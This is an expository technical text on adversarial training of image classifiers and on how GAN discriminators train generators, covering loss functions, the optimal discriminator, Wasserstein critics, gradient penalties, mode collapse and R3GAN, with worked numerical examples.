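Mądry and colleagues explain that a single step produces only a very limited set of altered images. The network can learn to classify those correctly and still misclassify others within the budget. At small budgets the loss is close to linear around each image, so one step lands near the image PGD would have found, and training on the one-step image works. A random start makes the altered images more varied. It prevented the collapse at 8/255, where the network scored 35.77%, but at a larger budget the score with this method also fell to zero.

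Zhao and colleagues looked for the images that make training prone to collapse. They sorted each training batch by the network's confidence in the correct label, divided it into four groups, and raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when they raised the budget for high-confidence images, but became prone to collapse when they raised it for the lowest-confidence group, most of which the network already misclassified. They also divided batches of 128 images into 32 groups and lowered the budget to 4/255 for the four images with the lowest confidence. Accuracy rose by 1.06 points on unaltered images and by 0.47 and 0.41 points under two attacks.

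Their own method therefore gives each image a budget between 4/255 and 12/255 according to the network's confidence, and also adjusts the labels of misclassified images. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 60.44% and was still 59.70% at the end of training. They report that it beat ten-step methods with about a tenth of the computation. The comparison they emphasize uses PGD, which can overstate a defense's robustness. MART, one of the ten-step methods, scored 54.83% under PGD but 47.74% under AutoAttack.

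As a safeguard, the engineer can run a short multi-step attack on held-out images after every pass through the data. If accuracy on the attacked images collapses, they can return to an earlier version of the model and continue training with a smaller perturbation budget or more attack steps.

### Is the loss of ordinary accuracy inherent?

Bunzel measured how much accuracy robust models lose by comparing them with ordinary models of the same design. For models with an exact match, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. It was only 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 under a weaker kind of attack, which limits the overall size of the change to 0.5. The real loss may be somewhat larger, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had trained on extra data.

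Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that this kind of loss of accuracy is inherent. Extending the linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the strong input points to the wrong class in 5% of images, while the 100 weak inputs together almost always identify the right one. An ordinary classifier can then be nearly perfect by relying on the weak inputs. To be right on 99% of images, it has to follow them in at least four fifths of the cases where they disagree with the strong input.

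The weak inputs differ between the classes by only 0.030 on average, and the adversary can move each of them by 0.031. If they differ in no other way, the adversary can make the weak inputs of one class look like those of the other. In the 95% of images where the strong input is right, the weak inputs now disagree with it, and the classifier follows the strong input at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong input gets 95% right with or without the attack, so no amount of training data would remove the conflict.

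Real photographs may not have this structure. People classify slightly altered photographs about as well as the originals, so features that are both accurate and robust must exist. Training for robustness may reduce accuracy on unaltered images only because the data is too limited, the networks are too small or the training methods are poor. The leaderboard partly supports this view, since the best CIFAR-10 result improved by about 6 points on unaltered images and 31 points on attacked ones between 2017 and 2024. If accuracy and robustness were in strict conflict, one should have fallen as the other rose. However, nobody has closed the gap entirely on a standard test. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a different definition of robustness would reconcile the two, but their largest network still scored only 89.01% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

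Researchers also disagree about why adversarial training fails on the hardest images. The usual explanation is that the network hasn't learned them well enough, so some methods give them more weight. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that the network learns them too thoroughly. They measured how far perturbing an image moved the scores that a CIFAR-10 network gives the ten classes. In an ordinary network tested with random noise, the scores moved further on images it misclassified than on those it got right. In an adversarially trained network attacked with PGD, they moved less on the misclassified images.

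Wang and Liu conclude that the network had already learned to keep its scores steady on these images, which is the aim of the training, and that it failed because the boundary between classes ran too close to them. Training for even steadier scores would teach the network to treat the alteration as noise, although it contains information about where the boundary should be. Their method instead trains the network to change its scores smoothly, so that half the alteration produces about half the change. They report that it is more accurate than four standard methods on both unaltered and attacked images.

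The score movements could also be small because the network was never confident about these images. Wang and Liu count an image as a failure if the network misclassifies the altered version, even if it also misclassified the original. An attack doesn't need to move the scores far on those images, or on images near a boundary. Comparing only images that the network first classified correctly, with similar confidence, would help to separate the two explanations.

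Other evidence suggests that giving difficult images stronger attacks or more weight can lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues improved accuracy both with and without an attack by attacking those images less, though in single-step training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares MAIL, which gives more weight to images near the boundary, with AWP, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. On CIFAR-10, MAIL scored 79.50% without an attack and 39.60% under AutoAttack, while AWP scored 81.11% and 50.09%. But in one of the paper's CIFAR-100 comparisons, MAIL was 5.6 points better on unaltered images and 2.7 points worse under attack, so extra weight on hard images doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered ones.

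### When attacks improve ordinary accuracy

Training on adversarial inputs can also improve a model's accuracy on unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce their digit network's error on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or 10 fewer errors in 10,000 images. A larger version of the network had an error of 1.14% with ordinary training because it overfitted slightly. With adversarial training, its average error over five runs was 0.78%. Adversarial training helped here by limiting overfitting, which is less of a problem for a network that struggles to fit its training data.

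Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed, applies the idea to images without labels. It searches for the small change to an image that most alters the model's predicted probabilities, then trains the model to give the same prediction before and after the change. Because the search doesn't need the correct label, the model can be trained on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones.

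AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, improved the accuracy of large networks on ImageNet by training them on both altered and unaltered images. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the two kinds of image produce different patterns of signals inside a network. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales these signals by their average and spread. AdvProp uses one set of normalization layers for altered images and another for unaltered ones, and shares all other parameters between them. After training, the network uses only the normalization set for unaltered images.

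RobustBench cites AdvProp, along with work on language understanding and object detection, as uses of adversarial training that improve generalization. Models trained mainly to withstand attacks rarely show such a gain. Bunzel could compare 184 of these models with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and only two were more accurate on unaltered images, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

Adversarial training helps on average across many types of natural image degradation, including noise and blur, but it can reduce accuracy on some types. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%.

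## How a GAN's discriminator teaches the generator

A GAN improves its generator's images by computing a gradient with respect to their pixels, the same calculation an attack uses to make an image classifier mislabel a real photograph. The discriminator scores a generated image, and the gradient of the score gives the change to each pixel that would make the image look more real. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters to produce that change.

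### The objective and the algorithm

In the GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues write the contest as a minimax problem:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *G* is the generator and *D* is the discriminator. Real images *x* come from the distribution *p*_data. The generator's input *z* is a list of random numbers from a fixed distribution *p*_z, and *G*(*z*) is the image it makes from them. *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that *x* is real, and 𝔼 stands for an average.

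Apart from a factor of 2, *V* is the negative cross-entropy loss of a classifier with two classes, "real" and "generated". If the discriminator gives a real image a 0.8 probability of being real and a generated one 0.3, the pair contributes log 0.8 + log 0.7 ≈ −0.58. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 every time gets −1.39, and a perfect one gets 0. The generator can't affect the average over real images, so it can lower *V* only by raising *D*(*G*(*z*)).

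Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Generate *m* images from random inputs, and take *m* real images from the training set.
2. Move the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises *V* on these images.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the discriminator has had *k* updates.
4. Generate *m* new images. Keeping the discriminator fixed, move the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))).
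5. Return to step 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once per generator update (*k* = 1). Training the discriminator to completion before every generator update would take too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit its limited set of real images. But if the discriminator is updated too rarely, the generator may produce only a few kinds of image, a failure known as mode collapse. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) recommends one update of each network per step and reports that extra discriminator updates usually bring no clear improvement. As *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains, engineers need the discriminator only during training.

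### From a verdict to a correction

Let *s* be the discriminator's score before the program converts it into a probability, so that *D* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The chain rule connects this score to any parameter θ of the generator:

$$\frac{ds}{d\theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \cdot \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The sum runs over the pixel values *x*ᵢ of the generated image. The factor ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ comes from the discriminator and measures how much the score would rise if the pixel were brighter. The factor ∂*x*ᵢ/∂θ comes from the generator and measures how much the pixel would brighten if θ increased.

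Suppose an image has two pixels. Brightening the left one raises the discriminator's score at a rate of 2, and increasing the generator's parameter θ brightens that pixel at a rate of 0.5, so the left pixel contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the rate at which the score changes with θ. For the right pixel, the rates are −3 and 0.1, so it contributes −0.3. The total is 0.7, which is positive, so the generator should increase θ.

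The gradient from the discriminator has an entry for every pixel value, whereas a reward would be a single number for the whole image. Goodfellow compares the generator's training to an unusual kind of reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives the gradient of the reward as well as the reward, and the reward function changes as the discriminator learns. The method requires outputs that can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. Text generators need a different approach because words are discrete.

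The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, so flaws in the discriminator can mislead it. A change to the pixels can raise the score by making the image look more real or by exploiting a blind spot in the discriminator, as an adversarial example does. The alternating updates offer some protection, because images that exploit a blind spot enter the discriminator's next batch with the label "generated", and the discriminator can learn to recognise them.

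### The optimal discriminator

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains. For one particular image, let *a* be the density of real images there, *p*_data(*x*), and let *b* be the density of generated ones, *p*_g(*x*). The image contributes

$$a \log D + b \log(1-D)$$

to *V*. The derivative with respect to *D* is *a*/*D* − *b*/(1 − *D*). It falls as *D* rises, so the contribution is largest where the derivative is zero, at *D* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). The optimal discriminator is therefore

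$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If generated images of some kind are four times as common as real ones, *D*\* is 0.2 for that kind. Dividing *D*\* by 1 − *D*\* gives the ratio of the two densities, *p*_data/*p*_g. Training an ordinary classifier therefore estimates this ratio without a formula for either density, which Goodfellow considers the main technical difference between GANs and other generative models. The derivation assumes that the discriminator can choose its answer for each image independently. A real network can't do this, and it can also overfit or underfit because it learns from a limited number of examples.

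Substituting *D*\* into *V* shows what the generator would minimise if the discriminator were always optimal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. Let *M* be the average of *p*_data and *p*_g. The denominator of *D*\* is then 2*M*, and taking the factor of 2 out of both logarithms gives

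$$\max_D V = -\log 4 + KL(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, M) + KL(p_g \,\|\, M)$$

Half the sum of these two divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. The generator's best possible result is −log 4, or about −1.39, which it reaches only when its distribution equals the real one and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

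Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point, provided the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely in small steps. Updates to a network's parameters don't meet these conditions. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) points out that the proof therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, and that the two networks could oscillate instead.

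### A generator with two possible outputs

Suppose there are only two possible images, a cat and a dog. Half of the real images are cats and half are dogs, but the generator produces the cat 90% of the time. The optimal discriminator then gives

$$D^*(\text{cat}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.9} \approx 0.357 \qquad D^*(\text{dog}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.1} \approx 0.833$$

The average distribution *M* is 70% cats and 30% dogs. The KL divergence from *M* is 0.087 for the real images and 0.116 for the generated ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of these two values, about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

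Under the loss log(1 − *D*), each cat costs the generator −0.44 and each dog −1.79. Dogs are cheaper, so the generator can lower its average loss by producing them more often. Each percentage point that it moves from cats to dogs lowers the loss by about 0.0135. If the discriminator is optimal at every stage, its answers change as the generator improves:

| Generator's output | *D*\*(cat) | *D*\*(dog) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
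|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cats, 10% dogs | 0.357 | 0.833 | 0.102 |
| 70% cats, 30% dogs | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.021 |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The generator's cats are identical to the real ones. The discriminator gives them a low probability of being real only because the generator makes too many of them, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the image.

The example also shows why the discriminator has to keep learning. If the discriminator stayed as it is in the top row, the generator would do best by producing only dogs. An updated discriminator would then give dogs a 0.333 probability of being real and cats a probability of 1, so the generator would do better by switching to cats.

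### Towards real images and away from generated ones

With real photographs, the generator can also improve an image by changing its pixels slightly. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, derive the direction of that change. The optimal discriminator's score is log *p*_data − log *p*_g, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x s^*(x) = \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \nabla_x \log p_g(x)$$

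The gradient of log *p*_data points towards images that are more common in the real data. Subtracting the gradient of log *p*_g adds a push away from images the generator already produces often.

Suppose, for example, that each image is a single number. The real numbers follow a bell curve centered on 2 and the generated ones follow a bell curve centered on 0, both with a variance of 1. The discriminator's optimal score is then 2*x* − 2, which rises at a rate of 2 everywhere. The optimal discriminator gives a generated number at 0 a probability of 0.12 of being real, and the positive slope means that the generator can raise the score by making the number larger.

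The real data pull a generated number at 1 right with a strength of 1, and the other generated numbers push it right with the same strength. At −1, the real data pull it right with a strength of 3, and the other generated numbers push it left with a strength of 1. The slope is the total of the two, which is 2 in both cases, so the whole curve moves right without changing shape. The slope falls to 1 once the curve is centered on 1, and to zero once it is centered on 2, where the generator stops changing.

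### Why the original generator loss fails

At the start of training, generated images look like noise and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so *D* is close to 0. The original loss, log(1 − *D*), then gives the generator almost no gradient, because its derivative with respect to the score *s* is −*D*. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommend minimising −log *D* instead. Its derivative is −(1 − *D*), which is close to −1 when *D* is close to 0.

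| Discriminator's output for a generated image | Gradient size, original loss | Gradient size, alternative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The generator can instead be trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with every generated image labeled "real". When the discriminator confidently rejects an image, the gradient is close to 1, as it would be for a classifier that is confidently wrong.

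The choice of loss determines whether the generator learns mainly from images that fail to fool the discriminator or from those that nearly succeed. Suppose the discriminator gives 99 images in a batch a 0.01 probability of being real and gives one image a probability of 0.90. Under the original loss, that one image supplies 48% of the total size of the gradients on the scores. Under the alternative, it supplies 0.1%.

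Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting*, show that both losses push any single image in the same direction and differ only in the weight they give it. Because these weights vary from image to image, the two losses can still produce combined updates for a batch that point in different directions. With the alternative loss, the two networks no longer minimise and maximise the same quantity, so the contest is not strictly a minimax problem, but the equilibrium is the same. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes this loss as a frequent choice in practice.

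The alternative loss doesn't help if the score is flat around the generated images. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this can happen when real and generated images each occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Two such surfaces barely overlap, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly while its output is constant around almost every image, which makes the pixel gradient zero there. If the actual discriminator differs from this perfect one by less than ε, the gradient of the original loss with respect to the generator's parameters is smaller than *M*ε/(1 − ε), where *M* now measures how strongly the generator's images respond to its parameters.

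Their experiment suggests that real GANs come close to this situation. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even though the images after 25 passes looked very good. They report that under the alternative loss, the generator's updates also get worse as the discriminator improves, and that training becomes unstable.

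### Maximum likelihood

A generative model can also learn without an adversary. Maximum likelihood training raises the average of log *p*_g(*x*) over real examples, which is equivalent to minimising KL(*p*_data ‖ *p*_g). The model must be able to compute the probability of any given image. Because the probabilities sum to 1, raising them for real images lowers them for others, but training never uses images the model generates.

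Arjovsky and Bottou explain that under KL(*p*_data ‖ *p*_g), the penalty grows without limit as the probability the model gives a real image approaches zero, while the penalty for generating unrealistic images is very small. KL(*p*_g ‖ *p*_data) does the opposite, heavily penalizing unrealistic images but only slightly penalizing a model that gives real images a low probability.

Two faulty generators make the difference concrete. The real data are again half cats and half dogs.

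| Generator's output | KL(*p*_data ‖ *p*_g), used by maximum likelihood | KL(*p*_g ‖ *p*_data) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only dogs | Infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 25% cats, 25% dogs, 50% static | 0.69 | Infinite | 0.22 |

The generator that produces static half the time scores better under maximum likelihood, because it covers both animals. The one that never produces a cat scores better under the reverse KL divergence. The two are equally bad under the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

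Goodfellow doubts that this explains why GANs produce sharper images than models trained by maximum likelihood, or why they leave out parts of the data, although he and other researchers once thought it did. First, GANs that use an approximation of the maximum likelihood divergence still produce sharp images and leave out much of the data. Second, a generator that minimised KL(*p*_g ‖ *p*_data) would cover as many kinds of image as it could represent, but GANs often cover fewer. He concludes that a defect in the training procedure causes the omissions, and that the cause of the sharpness is unclear.

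The first GANs also had no clear lead over other models. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated how probable real test images were under each generator. On handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225, compared with 214 for the next best model. On faces, it scored 2,057, compared with 2,110 for the best model. They warned that the estimate is noisy and works poorly for large images.

### A fixed source of fake examples

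Noise-contrastive estimation adds fake examples but no opponent that learns. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, train a classifier to separate real examples from artificial noise. The model that they want to learn, *p*_m, is part of the classifier:

$$D(x) = \frac{p_m(x)}{p_m(x) + q(x)}$$

Here *q* is the density of the noise, which never changes. According to *f-GAN* (2016), it is typically a bell curve with the same mean and covariance as the data. Training maximises the same *V* as a GAN's discriminator does, and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

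$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[(1-D)\,\nabla \log p_m] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}[D\,\nabla \log p_m]$$

The update makes real examples more probable and noise less probable, both in proportion to the classifier's error. Unlike maximum likelihood, the method works directly for models whose probabilities don't sum to 1, because the penalty on noise stops the model from raising its values everywhere.

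Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) works poorly when the noise is too easy to tell from real data. If the classifier gives real examples a probability of 0.999 and noise 0.001, both weights in the gradient are 0.001 and learning almost stops, even if the model is still poor. Noise with the right average brightness contains no eyes or whiskers, so a classifier can reject it without learning what either looks like. Goodfellow's 2014 paper reports that models trained against overly simple noise often underfit badly. Using more noise examples helps in theory. Gutmann states in *NCE and its Generalizations* that the method approaches the accuracy of maximum likelihood as the number of noise examples per real example grows.

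A GAN's discriminator avoids this weakness because its fake examples come from the current generator. Once the generator can draw fur, fur no longer separates real images from generated ones, and the discriminator has to use another feature, such as the number of legs. But the discriminator is trained only on real and generated images. If the generator never draws cats, there is no generated image near a cat for the gradient to improve. In the two-outcome example, the generator still drew some cats and some dogs, so it could adjust the proportions.

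A GAN can imitate maximum likelihood only with a different generator loss. Goodfellow showed that the loss for each generated image has to be −eˢ, where s is the discriminator's score for the image. This equals −*p*_data/*p*_g when the discriminator is optimal. The size of the loss's gradient on the score is *D*/(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's probability that the image is real. The gradient is about 0.01 when *D* is 0.01 and 99 when *D* is 0.99, so one image at 0.99 counts as much as 9,801 images at 0.01. An untrained generator almost never produces an image that scores so high, so the estimated gradient varies greatly from batch to batch.

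### Is failure the better teacher?

A GAN seems to be strong evidence that a model learns better from failure than from good examples. The generator never receives a real image, and with the alternative loss, its worst outputs contribute most to its training. Goodfellow considers it an advantage that the generator never sees the training images directly, because it then has little opportunity to copy them.

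The generator still depends on real images through the discriminator. If the discriminator were trained only on generated images, zero would replace *p*_data in the formula for *D*\*, and the best answer would be 0 for every image. The score would have no slope, so it would mark each image as fake without indicating how to change it. Training only on real images would be just as useless, because the best answer would always be 1. Goodfellow notes that the discriminator can be seen as a teacher that shares its estimate of the density ratio with the generator, as well as an adversary.

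The bell-curve example shows what real and generated samples each contribute to the generator's training. The real data provides the target, and without its pull the outputs would only move away from each other. The push away from generated numbers keeps the outputs varied. Without it, they would all move to 2, the most common real value. This push also stops the updates once the two distributions match, because it then cancels the pull of the real data.

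Goodfellow's 2014 paper contains a sharper counterexample. He modified noise-contrastive estimation so that the noise source is a fresh copy of the model after every update. The fakes are then as hard as possible, and the classifier gives every example a probability of 0.5. The gradient becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla \log p_m] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_m}[\nabla \log p_m]$$

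The classifier sees as many fakes as real examples, but the fakes' average contribution to the gradient is zero, because the model's probabilities always sum to 1 and any increase must be matched by a decrease elsewhere. Only the average over real examples remains, and it is half the gradient of maximum likelihood. This result depends on the learning taking place inside the classifier and on the probabilities summing to 1. It doesn't carry over to a GAN, where the generator learns and the comparison with its own outputs does affect the update.

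Results from recent image generators suggest that comparing real and generated data matters more than using a discriminator to do it. Peng and colleagues trained a fast generator to do in one step what a slower diffusion model does in many. In one version, a discriminator supplied the training signal. In another, the slower model estimated the gradient of log *p*_data, and a second model, trained on the fast generator's outputs, estimated the gradient of log *p*_g. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The best version with only a discriminator scored 2.31, and the best with only the two gradient estimates scored 2.18. Their full method, which uses both signals and other improvements, scored 1.39.

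Liu and colleagues removed the separate discriminator because it takes up memory and tends to make training unstable. Their generator also learns to imitate its own current outputs when given an altered version of the prompt, which gives it an estimate of *p*_g to compare with the real data. They used the method to adapt Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter text-to-image model. On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, the adapted model scored 0.89 in one step, while the original scored 0.87 in 50 steps.

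## Keeping the discriminator's signal useful

When GAN training fails, it usually does so in one of four ways. The discriminator separates real from generated images so well that the gradient it gives the generator vanishes, the two networks oscillate without converging, the generator produces only a few kinds of image, or the discriminator memorises its training data. Most remedies limit how steeply the discriminator's score can change between similar images.

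### When real and generated images don't overlap

Arjovsky and Bottou showed that the gradient can vanish when real and generated images occupy separate thin surfaces. The generator's design makes its surface thin. If it turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel image, which has 12,288 values, its images can vary in at most 100 independent directions.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a simple example in which the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't guide the generator. The real data are points on a vertical line at horizontal position 0, and the generated data are points on a parallel line at position θ. The divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so moving the generated line from 10 to 0.01 leaves it unchanged. In training, the discriminator's accuracy soon reaches 100%, its loss falls towards zero and the images stop improving.

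Their remedy is to minimise the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the generated points would have to move to match the real ones. In the example it is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other. A network called a critic estimates it by solving

$$W = \max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)]$$

where the slope of *f* may not exceed 1 anywhere. If θ is positive, the best critic falls by 1 for every unit to the right. Its average is 0 on the real line and −θ on the generated one, so the difference is θ. The critic's slope is equally strong at any distance. Without the limit, the critic could increase the difference forever by multiplying its scores.

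Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by resetting any weight outside the range −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. They call this a "clearly terrible way" to do it, because a wide range makes the critic slow to train and a narrow one can make the gradient vanish in a deep network. Two later methods replaced it:

- Gulrajani and colleagues added a gradient penalty. As *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) describes, it applies to the critic's slope along the lines between real and generated examples. The penalty pushes the size of the slope towards 1.
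- Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. If a layer can triple the difference between two inputs, the program divides its weights by 3.

### Why the two networks circle

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a GAN with one parameter per player to show how training can go in circles. Every real example is the number 0, and the generator always outputs its parameter *x*. The discriminator scores a number by multiplying it by its own parameter *y*, and a high score means "generated". In the simplest version, the discriminator tries to raise *xy* and the generator tries to lower it. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0.

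The derivative of *xy* is *y* with respect to *x*, and *x* with respect to *y*. If both players update at once with step size *h*, the new values are

$$x' = x - hy \qquad y' = y + hx$$

Squaring and adding them gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium, however small *h* is. The discriminator's slope pushes the generator towards 0 but keeps growing until *x* reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. If the players take turns instead, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance.

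A gradient penalty damps this motion. The discriminator's slope is *y* everywhere, so the penalty is (γ/2)*y*², where γ sets its strength. The discriminator's update becomes

$$y' = y + h(x - \gamma y)$$

The table follows both versions from the same start, with *h* = 0.5 and γ = 1.

| Step | No penalty (*x*, *y*) | Distance from 0 | With penalty (*x*, *y*) | Distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
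| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | 1.25 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.06 |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.5) | 1.56 | (0, 0.56) | 0.56 |
| 6 | (−1.83, 0.69) | 1.95 | (−0.42, 0) | 0.42 |

At step 4 of the penalised game, the generator has reached 0 and the slope is already shrinking. The next few steps overshoot by less, and the players spiral inward. For a penalty strength γ up to 2, the spiral shrinks only if the step size *h* is smaller than γ. At γ = 2, the rotation disappears.

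The penalty works because it pulls the discriminator's slope towards zero, where it should be once the generator's output is right. A Wasserstein critic's slope stays at 1 or −1 until *x* changes sign, and then has to flip. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of critic updates per generator update generally doesn't converge in this game. They found the same for Gulrajani's version, although it has worked well in practice.

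For full-sized GANs, they proposed two penalties that pull the slope towards zero. R1 measures it on real images and R2 on generated ones:

$$R_1 = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big] \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here *D* is the discriminator's raw score. They proved that, under some assumptions, either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover early training, when the networks are far from equilibrium. In their image experiments, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with R1 remained stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

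### Mode collapse

A collapsed generator produces similar images from different random inputs, though each image may look realistic. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the ordinary loss, which scores each image on its own. If a single boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving every image just across it, without having to spread the images among the different kinds of real image.

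A relativistic loss compares each generated image with a real one. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed it in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). With σ for the function that converts a score into a probability, the generator minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(\text{generated}) - D(\text{real})\big)$$

Suppose the discriminator scores a generated image 2 and a real one 5. Under the alternative generator loss, which labels generated images "real", the gradient on the generated image's score has size 0.12, because the score is already above 0, the boundary between fake and real. Under the relativistic loss, the gradient has size 0.95, because the score is still 3 points below the real image's.

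Huang and colleagues tested the ordinary and relativistic GAN losses on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits and so come in 1,000 kinds. With both the R1 and R2 penalties, a GAN trained with the ordinary loss produced 693 kinds, and one trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. With R1 alone, training diverged under both losses. Huang and colleagues also proved that relativistic training doesn't always converge without a penalty, so the relativistic loss improves variety but doesn't make training stable by itself.

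### A discriminator that memorises

A discriminator that trains on the same real images many times can learn to recognise them individually. Its gradient then carries little information about what makes other images realistic. Training a Wasserstein critic for longer makes its estimate more accurate in theory, but *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) warns that training it to convergence would overfit the training set.

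The clearest symptom of overfitting is a gap between the discriminator's scores for real training images and for real images it hasn't seen. Its gradients can also start to differ in size between real and generated images. In the failed StackedMNIST runs, the gradient on generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that links such explosions to the discriminator memorising real images. R1 alone doesn't prevent this because it doesn't constrain the discriminator on generated images.

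Data augmentation randomly shifts, rotates or otherwise alters both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. This makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise the training images and makes the two sets overlap more. But the choice of alterations affects what the generator learns, because the discriminator learns to classify images with those alterations as real.

### Which tricks are still needed

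StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN from 2019, relies on many techniques that researchers added one at a time to improve stability or image quality. Huang and colleagues removed them, switched to the relativistic loss with R1 and R2, and then modernised the networks to produce R3GAN. The table gives the FID of each version on photographs of faces, after equally long training with networks of roughly the same size.

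| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Techniques removed | 12.46 |
| New loss added | 11.65 |
| Modern residual networks | 9.95 |
| Wider layers with grouped connections | 7.05 |

The removed techniques included random noise inside the generator, a special scaling of the learning rate, and a statistic that lets the discriminator detect when a batch lacks variety. R3GAN does better without them, so none is essential. However, the new loss accounts for only 0.8 of the 5.4 points gained after the removal, and the new networks for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the network changes possible. Training the final networks with the old loss would test this more directly.

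As precautions, R3GAN still starts with specially scaled weights and uses no normalization layers or momentum, which would carry earlier updates into later ones. The strength of the penalties also needs tuning. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), which used the same loss outside image generation, tried several schedules before choosing one that lowered the penalty from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

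With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 in one step, while EDM, a diffusion model, scored 2.23 with 79 network evaluations. R3GAN's recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the generator covers, was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

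### GAN losses after diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in most image generation because they are easier to train and scale up. They start from noise and remove it over many steps, which makes them slow. Models that generate images in one or a few steps tend to produce blurry results when trained only to copy a slower model's outputs, so developers often use a discriminator at the end of training to restore sharp detail.

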